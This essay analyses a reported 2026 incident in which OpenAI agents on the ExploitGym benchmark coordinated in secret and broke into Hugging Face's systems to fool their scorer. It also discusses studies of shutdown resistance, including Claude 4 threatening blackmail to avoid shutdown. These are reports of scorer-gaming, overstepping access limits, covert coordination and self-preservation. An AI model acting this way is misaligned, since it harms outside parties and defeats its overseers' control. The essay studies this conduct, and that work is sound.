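In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the required way.

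Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

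Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded a month later that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would help them fool it.

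As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing under the scorer OpenAI was using. Someone who worked out the best policy under that scorer would have predicted a quick, dishonest submission and no attack on another company. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer was stricter. Knowing the written reward isn't always enough to predict how much power an agent will seek, even if the agent cares only about its score.

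A faulty reward explains part of what happened. An agent with an impossible task scores nothing by working honestly, so cheating raises its expected score even if it has only a 1% chance of success. An agent with an 80% chance of solving its task honestly has much less to gain from cheating and might lose the points it would have earned. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. In *Instrumental Choices*, too, agents took the most shortcuts when the official route was blocked.

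But the reward fault explains only the motive to cheat. The agents also sought information, a means of communication, control over their own records and entry to another company's systems, each useful because it might help them pass. Agents with many different hacking tasks worked together on methods that would serve them all. Omohundro and Bostrom described this pattern, so the incident is an example of both a reward fault and instrumental power-seeking. It is a narrow example of convergence, though, because every agent was trying to satisfy the same kind of scorer. Unlike the agents in the toy simulations with faulty rewards, these agents could reach outside systems.

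Survival seems to have mattered less to the agents than the theorems about shutdown might suggest. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while providing information to the others. Some of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed they could no longer pass. Even so, METR found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers", although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. Rewarding each agent for its own flag doesn't directly reward it for helping another. Training may have given the agents habits or goals that the ExploitGym scorer doesn't describe, as one would expect from Turner's later view.

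OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was the main driver of the incident, and that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May and judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security. If agents had earned more reward by cooperating earlier in training, the updates would have strengthened cooperation. This explanation is a guess, because METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

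These numbers don't measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The agents were working under reduced safeguards on tasks that asked them to hack, and OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The 700 agents also didn't decide independently, since they read each other's messages and a few coordinators assigned much of the work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, more than 90% joined the attack. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never took part in the board, and nobody knows how many of them would have joined the attack if they had found the board.

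### Goals, scenarios and deployed objectives

An agent's behaviour is usually compatible with several goals. A model that disables a shutdown script might be trying to finish the maths problems, to survive or to solve what it takes to be a puzzle. Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, as the DeepMind team did when it told models that another system would replace them. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, such as recommending that a stronger system replace a weaker one except when the model is itself the weaker system.

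An agent's written reasoning provides further evidence, and METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included it. But agents may omit or misdescribe the reasons for their actions, and METR had to rely on AI systems that were often unreliable to read most of the material. The shutdown tests are also limited because they gave models a task in the prompt, so they can't show how a model would behave when pursuing a goal it had picked up in training that nobody had asked for.

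Researchers also choose the scenarios, often to find out whether a behaviour can happen at all. In an example that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that the model can resist shutdown, but few real inboxes contain both a threat to the agent and the means to prevent it. The Hugging Face incident involved no such script, but it became known because it went badly wrong. There is no matching record of the times when more access would have helped an agent and the agent did not take it.

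Models may behave better or worse when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for the developer conversations. Transcripts of real use averaged about the same as the developer conversations. Failures to stop were no more common in the developer conversations than on Terminal-Bench, which looked most like a test.

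None of these studies samples the objectives that people give to agents. The developer conversations come closest, but they cover only programming, and the researchers wrote the shutdown requests. The 1.4% average for those conversations gives each of the seven models equal weight. Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of the conversations and four models never failed, so the rate in practice could be close to zero or more than four times the average, depending on which models people use. A better estimate would require a sample of real tasks, weighted by how often people assign them, and a judgement of whether staying on or gaining access would help with each one. The agents would then need a real opportunity to stay on or gain access, which is hard to provide safely.
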